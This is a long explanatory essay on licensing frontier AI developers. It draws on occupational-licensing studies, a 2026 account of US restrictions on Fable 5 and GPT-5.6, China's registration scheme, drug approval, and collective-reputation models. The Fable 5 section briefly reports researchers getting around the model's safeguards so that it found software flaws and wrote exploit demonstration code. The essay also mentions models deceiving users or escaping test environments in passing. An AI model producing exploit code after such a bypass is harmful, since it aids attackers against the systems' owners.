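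The main difference from AI is that people already knew how to prevent many of these deaths. Infection after childbirth caused 38% of maternal deaths in the period, and a midwife could learn to keep her hands clean. Mississippi didn't require an examination, and judged applicants partly on cleanliness and character. Some AI precautions are fairly well understood, such as limiting who can copy a model's weights, but nobody knows an equally simple way to stop a model from deceiving its users. The midwifery result therefore supports requirements for basic security more than a general judgment that a developer is "safe".

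### Licenses that mostly raised prices

Research on other occupations is less favorable. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues analyzed more than a million requests for home improvement work on an American website. They scored the strictness of each state's rules for each occupation, based on fees, exams, experience and other conditions. A typical increase in strictness was the difference between Oregon's rules for pest controllers, who took two exams and paid $206, and Rhode Island's for plumbers, who paid $737 and also needed five years' experience.

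An increase of that size reduced the number of quotes customers received by 2.2% and raised the prices they paid by 3.2%. It had no detectable effect on their ratings or on how often they used the website again. The journal version (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) reached the same general conclusion.

Customers paid little attention to licenses when choosing whom to hire. The website took several days to verify each license and then displayed a badge, which let the researchers compare hiring just before and after the badge appeared. The badge made no significant difference to hiring, whereas a professional's first review increased the chance of being hired. In a separate survey of 5,219 people who had recently hired someone, fewer than 1% named licensing among their three main reasons. Reviews may make licenses unnecessary in markets like this, because a bad plumber soon collects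 complaints. They would be much less useful for preventing rare disasters, since a careless AI developer could have millions of satisfied customers before it caused an accident.

Farronato and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their data. Customers can't rate dangers they don't notice or harm to their neighbors, and the study may have been too small to detect very rare but serious mistakes. An AI license would mainly target those harms, so this evidence is stronger on competition and price than on safety.

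Other research has found broadly similar results. Farronato and colleagues report in their review that earlier studies found stricter rules either did not affect quality or reduced it for electricians, dentists, accountants and several other occupations. Studies of teachers found some improvement, mainly in high-income areas. Cox and Foster concluded in a review for the FTC that licensing frequently raises prices and that many restrictions don't seem to improve quality. A table in the Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists two studies that found no effect on dental health or pupils' test scores, but also a positive result for complaints about real estate brokers. The institute campaigns against licensing, so its inclusion of a favorable result is notable.

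Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared occupations that need a license in some states but not in others, and estimated that licensing destroys an average of 12% of the value that workers and consumers get from the occupation. Workers bear 70% of the loss and consumers 30%. If a license adds $10 to the price of a job, consumers are willing to pay about $8 more for the licensed work, so they end up only slightly worse off. A modest benefit to people outside the transaction could therefore make licensing beneficial overall. The estimate covers only workers and consumers, so we can't use it to determine whether an AI license would prevent enough harm to others to outweigh the losses it causes.

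### Day care, reactors and software engineers

These studies concern individual workers. Day care is closer to AI because an organization provides the service and the harm is accidental. In *Accidents Will Happen?*, Janet Currie and V. Joseph Hotz examined how state rules affected injuries to young children. They used a national survey that followed families over time, so they could compare the same child in different circumstances, and they checked the results against death records. Requiring caregivers to have training beyond high school reduced both fatal and nonfatal accidents. A later version of the paper also found that requiring directors to have more education reduced injuries.

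But the same rules made regulated care more expensive, which pushed some children out of it, and those children appeared to face a greater risk of injury. Other kinds of rules had mixed effects. The children's move out of regulated care is evidence for the danger in the screening example, where activity moves outside the licensed group. In AI, the businesses most likely to move would be those that can't afford a licensed model and choose an unlicensed one from abroad.

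Nuclear power is more like AI in the size of its companies and its possible accidents. But every commercial reactor in the United States needs a federal license, so researchers can't compare licensed reactors with unlicensed ones. The operator of Three Mile Island had a license when one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979. The accident shows that licensing can fail, but not how many other accidents the rules prevented.

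Licensing individual AI engineers, as Thomas suggests for safety officers, has a discouraging precedent. Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, recounts that Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998. The main professional society for computing opposed the idea as premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. A national licensing exam began in 2013, but its organizers dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Most employers could ignore licensing because the rules had broad exemptions and the authorities rarely enforced them. Thomas's plan avoids part of this problem because developers might need a licensed officer's signature to release a model. But it would still need a body of knowledge to test officers on.

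### How a dozen large companies differ

Rejecting one applicant matters more in an industry with only a dozen companies. In the home improvement study, stricter rules removed about one quote in 45, and most customers still had others to choose from. Rejecting one of 12 frontier developers would remove 8% of the companies, and perhaps much more of the industry's output. The price effects in plumbing could therefore understate those in AI. Having few companies does make supervision easier, since inspectors can visit 12 developers far more often than 12,000 plumbers. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, likewise found that suppliers have more reason to form an organization to enforce standards when there are few members and monitoring is cheap. Frontier AI has few developers, but monitoring each one is expensive.

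Company size also affects which applicants an entry requirement keeps out. A fee of several hundred dollars or a year of lost wages can discourage a capable plumber. Frontier developers can hire consultants to prepare their applications, so a requirement to produce documents would exclude almost none of them, but it could burden a new company that has good engineers and little money. Inspecting how well a data center resists intruders would be a better test, because polished paperwork wouldn't help a company pass.

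A midwife also keeps her training when she moves, but an AI company can lose its safety team in a month, change owners or adopt a new training method, and its license would still reflect the company as it was when it applied. Renewing licenses every ten years, as Jayapal proposes for her charters, would be far too slow to catch such changes without regular inspections in between. Tying requirements to events, such as the start of a much larger training run or the departure of the head of security, would help more than tying them to a fixed date.

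Nobody could quickly measure whether such a license worked. In the invented example, the chance of five years without a serious accident is about 33% with no examination and 63% with the strong one. Five quiet years would be weak evidence that the examination had helped, and one early disaster wouldn't prove that it had failed. Researchers could study midwives because thousands of women died every year. A licensor for AI would have to learn from smaller, more frequent failures, such as stolen passwords, skipped tests and models that break out of their test environments. It would have to check whether the companies with the best examination results have fewer of these failures.

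## Whether governments can judge developers competently and fairly

A licensing law would let officials keep a company's product off the market. To use that power well, they would have to recognize dangerous models and treat competing developers alike. The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 its government began deciding when the public could use certain new models.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

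Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary process, although some of his officials had earlier compared the oversight they wanted to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model".

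A developer could ask whether its unreleased model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners received the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30-day limit looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long good tests take.

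The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, but that clause limits only that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and a third gives companies no new rights to enforce in court. The Department of Commerce could still use its authority over exports, and did so ten days later.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

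Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defending computer systems. On the afternoon of June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

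The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers' prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes giving the same tasks to other models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several others found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

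If these results are right, the government forced one product off the market for something competing products could also do. But Anthropic ran the tests in its own defense, and officials may have had evidence they didn't share. Since the letter gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was sound.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing center, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government had also helped test Fable 5 before its launch. The officials who issued the order may therefore have acted without the agreement of the officials best able to judge the model.

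The export controls ended on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). In a letter to the company, he confirmed that exporting the models no longer required a license. He also recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

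Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score each technique on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A scale like this would let developers predict officials' decisions, but the companies drafting it would also be subject to it.

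### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and hadn't expected such tight limits.

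OpenAI's preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol began on June 26 with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each participant, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI added that this shouldn't become the normal way to release models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but objected to "the government picking the customers".

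The administration cleared a broad launch on July 7, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public got the model two days later. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). A company without Altman's access to cabinet members might have waited longer.

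OpenAI's experience is some evidence that officials weren't simply punishing Anthropic, which had been in a legal fight with the Department of Defense since February. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received a binding order three days after its launch, and its customers lost access overnight.

### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. The Financial Times had reported that CAISI and the NSA would play a crucial part in setting and monitoring standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. But the White House refused to disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

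In August, officials previewed the White House framework for testing AI models to selected technology companies. They largely left out smaller developers and those that publish their models (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. It still hadn't done so on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

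Governments have good reason to keep the questions in a cyberattack test secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them and attackers could learn from them. That doesn't justify hiding the review procedure, because a start-up that doesn't know how long a review takes can't plan a launch, while a company that has seen the framework can schedule its tests around it.

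Since September the administration has emphasized what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing". The accord he signed with six companies on September 29 has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification (National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*). On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several AI companies. He has warned that companies could use safety arguments to lobby for rules that protect them from competition (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)).

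The accord's signatories met officials again on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the same date. These commitments concern the companies' own controls and leave open how the government would decide whether to hold back another model.

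### Is this already licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has created a licensing system without a law, and that after the order against Anthropic no developer could treat a request as optional. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also uses the phrase "de facto". The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) is more restrained. It describes the cybersecurity order as voluntary in form but notes how much machinery the order creates for review before release.

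The process also puts pressure on developers to take part. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy observes that the test is classified, so a developer must take part to find out whether its model is covered. Developers that take part also help choose who gets early access, which may attract customers. A developer could decline, and the framework could become irrelevant, but Reddy thinks this is unlikely after what happened to Anthropic.

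The administration says it works voluntarily with companies to protect national security and opposes burdensome regulation. Officials worry that military intelligence users in China or Russia could misuse advanced models. On this view, the order against Anthropic was an ordinary use of export law against a specific threat, and it ended when the company dealt with the threat.

Both accounts are partly right. Anthropic legally needed a license to give foreigners access to its models between June 12 and June 30. OpenAI could legally have refused the request to limit GPT-5.6, but a company that expects an export order if it refuses will behave much as if the request were binding. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the system is still operating, because a company that complies quietly leaves no public record.

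### A statute, or no such power

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate, but it objects to secret and unlimited discretion. It gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. An administration could give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other's, or it could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

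Anthropic also wants a statute giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic stood to gain from such a process in June, but the statute would also give the government permanent power over Anthropic's own products.

People who share Jeremy Howard's fear that a licensing board would become dangerously powerful could instead conclude that if officials will use an export law to control a chatbot, they may abuse a law written for that purpose even more. Such a law would also outlast the present administration, and its safeguards would depend on future officials and judges.

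The government acted without a licensing statute, which weakens this second lesson. Unless Congress also limited the export powers, officials could go on using them. The FRONTIER Act creates an emergency power and bars other officials from restricting models on the same grounds. Opponents of any such power would need a law that only takes power away, and they would have to accept that nobody could stop a release that really was dangerous.

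### Registration in China

Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. The agency had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to register it.

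A 2024 technical standard set out the criteria and lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Reviewers also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept much the same approach.

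Companies can carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone else, and officials then review the results. Published pass marks help new companies prepare, and the hundreds of registrations show that the system hasn't limited the market to a few firms. But the pass marks make the test look more objective than it is, because someone still has to decide which answers are acceptable, and a category as broad as "core socialist values" gives officials wide power over speech. The Center for American Progress fears that an American administration could secretly demand similar control over content as a condition of release.

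The pass marks also don't measure catastrophic risks, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's network, help someone make a pathogen or escape its developer's control. A chatbot could refuse every political question it is supposed to refuse and still be excellent at hacking. China's experience shows that a government can run a registration system for hundreds of AI services, but it is weak evidence that officials can judge the dangers that frontier licensing is meant to address.

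### What carries over from drug approval

Drug regulators have decades of practice at judging unfamiliar products. Daniel Carpenter, who has long studied the FDA, calls its method "approval regulation". A company must run experiments that meet a minimum standard, and it can't sell the product until officials have judged the results.

Several parts of drug regulation would suit AI, including putting the burden of proof on the company, approving a product for only some uses, and monitoring it after release. Drug companies test a medicine on a few people before giving it to thousands. A developer could similarly release a model to 20 companies before releasing it to the public, as OpenAI did.

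Other parts of the drug-approval model fit AI badly. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note that AI products are hard to define, that their unfamiliar risks are hard to estimate, and that their harms can spread. A bad medicine mostly harms the people who take it, while a stolen model can harm people who never used it. Responsibility is also divided when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the service. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests, which might make approval more workable later.

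Carpenter's research also helps predict how a licensor would behave. In *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the FDA, he explains much of the agency's conduct by its concern for its reputation. In the early 1960s one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. When doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies, she became a national hero. Patients who die waiting for a good drug are much harder to identify, so officials usually get less blame for delay than for approving something harmful.

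Suppose another week of testing would prevent $50 million of expected harm but cost users $200 million in lost benefits. The public would be better off if a licensing official approved the model now. But an official who expects all of the blame for the harm and only a tenth of the blame for the delay weighs $50 million for the harm against $20 million for the delay, and keeps testing.

The pressure may be different in AI because the harm from delay is unusually visible. Fable 5 already had customers when it became unavailable, and a developer that loses sales every week will complain loudly. AIDS activists put similar pressure on the FDA in the 1980s, and the agency began to approve urgent drugs faster. Both American restrictions in 2026 ended within three weeks, although the problems may simply have been easy to fix. A licensor might be too cautious after an accident and too lenient after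 a long period without one.

Carpenter has also shown that a regulator can favor established companies without being controlled by them. The first drug for a disease gets more attention than the fifth from patients, who have no alternative, so officials have more reason to review it quickly. They may also know a large company's work better and need less time to trust its evidence. A start-up could therefore wait longer than Google even if every official were honest, so figures on waiting times alone wouldn't prove favoritism.

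### What a competent and fair decision would require

Developers would need to know the criteria in advance. A regulator could publish the dangers it tests for, the level that counts as too dangerous and the safeguards that would lower the risk, while keeping the test questions secret. It should also compare each model with those already on sale. Otherwise it might again restrict one company for an ability that its competitors' models also have.

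Deadlines would limit a regulator's power to block a product by ignoring it, but they can also rush decisions. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before an FDA deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, though FDA officials disputed the data. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could release its model if the regulator missed the deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, officials could delay without ever defending their decision. Allowing the regulator a single extension, with written reasons, would be a reasonable compromise.

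When a government refuses to approve a model, it should explain which test the model failed and what would change the result. The FDA does this in letters to drug companies, which can then do more work and apply again. Some of the explanation for an AI model might have to stay classified, but the developer's staff with security clearances could still read it. Anthropic fixed the reported problem within weeks of seeing the evidence, and a proper explanation on June 12 would have let it start immediately.

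Appeals have to be quick, because winning in court two years after a planned release would do a developer little good. ARI's 72-hour limit on emergency orders, after which the government must go to court, makes officials responsible for acting quickly. For ordinary refusals, a panel of technical experts could hear the dispute first, and a judge could then check whether the regulator had followed its own rules.

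These protections would not make a bad test accurate. The regulator needs people who can run a model themselves, look for ways around its safeguards and notice when a developer has chosen an easy experiment. The FINRA-style proposals would let a private body pay for such people, but the government would still need enough of them to check that body's work. CAISI already tests models, and the Fable 5 case suggests an inexpensive improvement, which is to require officials to get a written opinion from a model's testers before withdrawing it.

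## How one firm's failure changes what people believe about the others

Even a competent licensor will sometimes approve a company that later causes an accident. Outsiders then have to judge whether only that company was careless or whether the examination lets careless companies through, in which case other license holders may be careless too. Theories of how people make this judgment come from research on groups including corrupt officials, apple growers and chemical companies.

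### Judging members by their group

Outsiders judge a person by his group when they know only part of his past. If they knew all of it, they could ignore the group, but they must know some of it for him to gain anything by behaving well. Tirole built what he believed was the first formal model of this problem in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; final version published 1996).

The members of his groups are individuals, such as officials or suppliers, who deal with a new customer in each period. The customer decides whether to trust a member with important work or only with work where cheating would do less harm. Some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the gain from cheating against the trust they might lose. A customer sometimes finds out that a member has cheated, but often doesn't.

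A group that includes opportunists can settle into one of two stable states. If the opportunists behave, customers trust anyone with no known offenses, which makes a clean record worth keeping. If the opportunists cheat, customers also suspect people with clean records, because many of them have cheated without being caught. Opportunists then gain nothing by being honest, so they keep cheating and the suspicion remains justified.

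Some invented numbers show how a group gets stuck in the bad state. Suppose 40% of a town's builders are always honest, 10% always cheat and 50% are opportunists. Each year one in ten retires and a newcomer takes his place. A customer has a 50% chance of learning that a builder has ever cheated, and she offers major work only to someone she thinks is at least 80% likely to be honest. While the opportunists behave, a builder with no known offenses is 94% likely to be honest, so he gets major work, which is worth an extra $100,000 a year to him. Cheating would save him $35,000 a year. If an opportunist values each later year 15% less than the one before, a career of cheating would gain him about $233,000 but cost him about $283,000 in lost work, so he stays honest.

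Then, for one year, cheating becomes so profitable that every opportunist does it. Conditions return to normal the next year, but customers still distrust builders. The builders who cheated have little left to protect, so they keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but customers can't tell them from older builders who escaped notice. Even if no newcomer ever cheated, customers wouldn't offer major work again until the eighth year, when enough of the old cheats would have retired. For a newcomer in the first year, seven years of cheating are worth about $159,000, while the trust he could lose afterward is worth at most $107,000, so he cheats too. The following year's newcomers face the same choice, and customers remain suspicious even after all the original cheats have retired. In this example, even a crackdown that stopped all cheating for one year would fail, because the distrust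 would last longer than the crackdown.

Tirole applies the same reasoning to the workers in a firm. Someone who buys a car doesn't know who assembled it, so only the manufacturer can punish a careless worker. After a period of lax management, the manufacturer may have to replace its whole workforce to restore its reputation. A licensor in a similar position might have to suspend every license and re-examine every holder.

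The trap depends on customers not knowing how long each member has belonged to the group. A public register would show when each AI developer got its license, so a company that joined after a scandal could point to the date. But it would have passed the same examination as the company that failed, and customers who doubted the examination would have no track record to judge the newcomer by. Newcomers would therefore benefit most if the licensor visibly changed the examination.

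### A good name that members use up

*Collective Reputation and Quality* (Winfree and McCluskey, 2005) compares a group's reputation to a shared natural resource such as a fishery, where each boat keeps all the fish it catches but bears only part of the damage to the stock. A firm depletes the group's reputation when it sells poor products at the high price that good products earned in the past.

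In their model, N identical firms sell under one name, and buyers can't tell which firm made a product. The price, p, depends on the group's reputation, R, which gradually moves toward the average quality of what the firms sell. If q is the quality each firm chooses and c is its cost, the market settles where

p′(R\*) = (1 + rN/s) × c′(q\*)

The left side is the increase in price from a slightly better reputation. On the right, c′ is the cost of slightly better quality, r is the interest rate and s is how quickly buyers notice a change in quality. Adding firms raises N, so the two sides balance only at a lower quality, where improvements cost less. Each firm pays the full cost of its own improvements but shares the benefit with more rivals.

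Suppose that the interest rate is 5%, that reputation closes the gap with actual quality at a rate of 50% a year, and that each further improvement costs more than the last. Quality is measured on a scale where 100 is the level at which another improvement would cost exactly what it added to the price. A firm on its own would choose a quality of 91, while each of 12 firms sharing a reputation would choose 45. A minimum standard of 91 would make all 12 better off. Quality doesn't fall below 45 because each firm expects the others to cut quality too if their shared reputation suffers. A firm that expected its 11 rivals to maintain their quality whatever it did would choose about 8.

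In Washington state, one grower's stale apple could put customers off other growers' fruit, because the "Washington Apple" sticker showed only where the fruit came from. The grading system rewarded color, shape and size but mostly ignored taste. So the industry persuaded legislators to stop growers from selling the previous year's apples as fresh after October 1. A packing company sued, and in September 2002 a judge ruled for the company.

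Winfree and McCluskey's result depends on buyers not knowing which firm made a product. AI customers know whose chatbot they are using, so they can blame its developer for bad writing even if the developer is licensed. But a developer could neglect precautions that customers can't see, such as security, and still benefit from the public's trust in the license.

Average quality may also be the wrong measure for rare disasters. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (2014), which includes a case study of European chlorine companies, models an industry's reputation as a "weak link" good, which depends on the weakest contributor. If thieves steal a model from one licensed developer and use it to shut down a power grid, excellent security at the other 11 will do little to reassure the public.

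### The reputation commons

In a 2002 book chapter, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett gave the name "reputation commons" to the reputation that firms in an industry share. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that such a commons arises as soon as what one firm does affects how people judge another.

A rival's mistake can also hurt a company whose own reputation is undamaged. Barnett and King point out that regulators often apply one policy to a whole industry, either because that is easier or because they can't tell who is at fault. The American government couldn't work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee toward the cleanup. Congress might similarly respond to an accident at one AI developer by delaying every developer's releases by three months. Even the most careful developer would have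 to wait, though its customers might still trust it completely.

Firms can respond in two ways. They can reduce the threat to the whole industry, by improving everyone's conduct or by reassuring the public together, or they can help outsiders tell good firms from bad ones. A strict license that every developer must hold can improve conduct, but it doesn't help outsiders tell developers apart, because all of them have it. A certificate with several grades would help more, but if a developer with the top grade failed, people would have reason to doubt all the other top grades.

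According to Barnett and King, outsiders can use membership of a scheme to tell which firms are better only if the scheme meets four requirements. Weak firms must find it too costly to join, and strong firms must find it worthwhile. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check that members follow the rules. And outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms. Customers can do this by switching to another developer's model, but people harmed by a model they never bought can't.

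A careful company could publish its own evidence instead. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, doubts that this works well when competitors publish nothing. Outsiders need something to compare the figures with, and activists may target the one company that has given them something to examine. Suppose a developer reports that outsiders got around its safeguards 14 times last year. That could be the best record in the industry, but it will look like the worst if rivals don't publish their figures.

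### What observers learn from one failure

When one licensed company fails, how much confidence people should lose in another depends on what they believed about the license beforehand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that observers are 80% sure the license is strict. A licensed company has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year if the license is strict and a 20% chance if it is lax. At the start of the year, observers therefore put each company's chance of a serious failure at 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%.

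If Company A fails, the license is less likely to be strict. Of its original 5.6% chance of failure, 1.6 percentage points came from the possibility that the license was strict and 4 points from the possibility that it was lax. The chance that the license is strict is now 1.6/5.6, or 29%. Company B has done nothing, but its expected failure rate rises to 0.29 × 2% + 0.71 × 20%, or 14.9% using unrounded probabilities. The table changes one assumption at a time.

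| | Belief that the license is strict, before and after A fails | B's expected failure rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 80% → 29% | 5.6% → 14.9% |
| Observers trusted the license from the start | 99% → 91% | 2.2% → 3.7% |
| Companies fail almost as often under a strict license (15%) as under a lax one (20%) | 80% → 75% | 16% → 16.25% |
| B has separate proof that its own rate is 2% | 80% → 29% | 2% → 2% |
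| Observers think there is an even chance that B's proof is sound | 80% → 29% | 3.8% → 8.4% |

A well-trusted license can survive one failure, but repeated failures soon damage it. If a second company then failed independently, belief that the license is strict would fall from 91% to 50%. The second failure would do much more harm than the first, even though it would be no worse. Barnett and King describe a similar pattern after major crises. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, small lapses in airline security that people had previously overlooked drew press attention and demands for stricter rules.

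Confidence can recover if the remaining companies avoid failures. In the original example, returning from 29% to 80% takes 12 company-years without a failure, which 11 remaining developers would accumulate in a little over a year. Suppose instead that the failures are rarer disasters, with a yearly chance of 0.1% under a strict license and 1% under a lax one. The first disaster still lowers confidence to 29%, because it is still ten times as likely under a lax license. But recovery takes about 255 company-years, or 23 years for the 11 developers, because even careless companies go most years without a disaster. The licensor could shorten the wait by replacing its examination, since the old failures would be weaker evidence about the new one.

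### When customers move to a rival

A company can gain customers from a competitor's failure even if people trust it less. Suppose companies A and B each have 100 customers when A fails. A loses 30 of them, of whom 18 go to B and 12 give up on licensed models. B also loses 10 of its own customers, who no longer trust any company with that license. The loss of those 10 is the contagion effect, and the gain of 18 is the competitive effect. B finishes with 108 customers, but the two companies together have lost 22.

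If A instead has 11 rivals of equal size and its 18 customers spread evenly among them, each rival gains fewer than two customers and still loses 10 of its own. Rivals are therefore most likely to profit from a failure when there are few of them, or when the failed company was much larger than they are. B's sales and share price reflect both the customers it gains and those it loses, so an increase in either doesn't show that the license kept the public's trust.

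Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, cite a study of breweries during state prohibitions. When one state prohibited alcohol, the number of breweries in neighboring states grew. But when too many of a state's neighbors had prohibition, the number of breweries there fell because brewing had begun to look illegitimate. The breweries were responding to bans, not to another company's accident, so the comparison with AI is loose. Still, it suggests that a company may gain from a rival's first setback but suffer if the setbacks continue.

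### Four conditions for shared damage

These models and examples suggest that a failure will do the most harm to other firms' reputations under four conditions.

The firms look alike to outsiders. Yue and Ingram note that firms in the same industry tend to use similar technology and management, so people treat one as typical of the rest. Holding the same license adds another similarity. But the firms that look most alike are usually also the closest competitors, so the company that is blamed most for a rival's failure may also be the one that the rival's customers switch to.

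The failure also has to seem informative about the common standard or technology. Customers learn very little about other developers' models when one developer's finance director steals from the company, but when a model escapes from a test environment that the licensor had approved, they learn a good deal about every company with the same approval. Accidents also cause more alarm when the technology is unfamiliar. Barnett and King quote psychologists who observed that a train wreck may kill many people without causing much public alarm, while a small accident at a nuclear waste site can cause a great deal, because people take it as a warning of worse to come. In this respect, frontier AI is much more like nuclear waste storage than rail travel. People also tend to give dramatic events too much weight, so their confidence may fall further than the Bayesian calculation justifies.

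A new license is not yet well trusted, and one holder's failure could damage it for years, because nobody has seen how its holders perform. The licensor could limit the damage by publishing realistic failure rates in advance. If people expect about one serious incident a year among 12 companies, the first incident gives them little new information. A licensor that presents its approval as a guarantee of safety stands to lose more trust from the same incident.

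Finally, the other firms lack separate, credible proof of their own quality. In the Bayesian example, good proof kept trust in B intact, though it wouldn't exempt B from a new industry-wide rule. Yue and Ingram write that good conduct can even attract attention, because activists sometimes target more responsible companies, believing they are more likely to give in.

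## When the damage is shared: evidence from other industries

Nobody can observe what BMW's sales would have been if Volkswagen had never cheated, so researchers have to estimate them, usually by looking at companies that the scandal shouldn't have affected. The choice of comparison group matters a great deal, because a scandal that hurts a whole industry leaves no unaffected companies in it.

### German cars

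In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted its diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) examined whether other German carmakers suffered too. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. For example, if German carmakers' sales fell by 5% while non-German carmakers' sales rose by 3%, the estimated effect would be a drop of 8 percentage points. The paper also estimated a demand model, which uses prices and sales to infer how much buyers value each car.

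After the scandal, buyers valued a car from one of the other German makers $2,057 less on average. This drove away as many buyers as a price rise of the same size would have. Bachmann and colleagues estimate that the spillover cut these makers' annual sales by 34.6%, relative to what they would otherwise have sold, not to the previous year's sales.

This is good evidence that one firm's failure hurts other firms that look similar to outsiders. But buyers may also have suspected that other German engineers were using the same trick. If so, they were judging a shared technology, and used nationality only to guess which firms shared it.

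*Categories as Bulkheads*, a study of car sales around the world, separates the effect of a brand's nationality from the effect of its ownership. Sales of German brands fell regardless of which company owned them, while Volkswagen's non-German brands sold more cars than expected. Buyers often don't know who owns a brand, so they punished innocent companies and spared part of the guilty one. A license for AI developers could similarly make one holder's failure hurt the others, because anyone could look up which companies held it, whereas few people know which developer's model runs inside the app they use at work.

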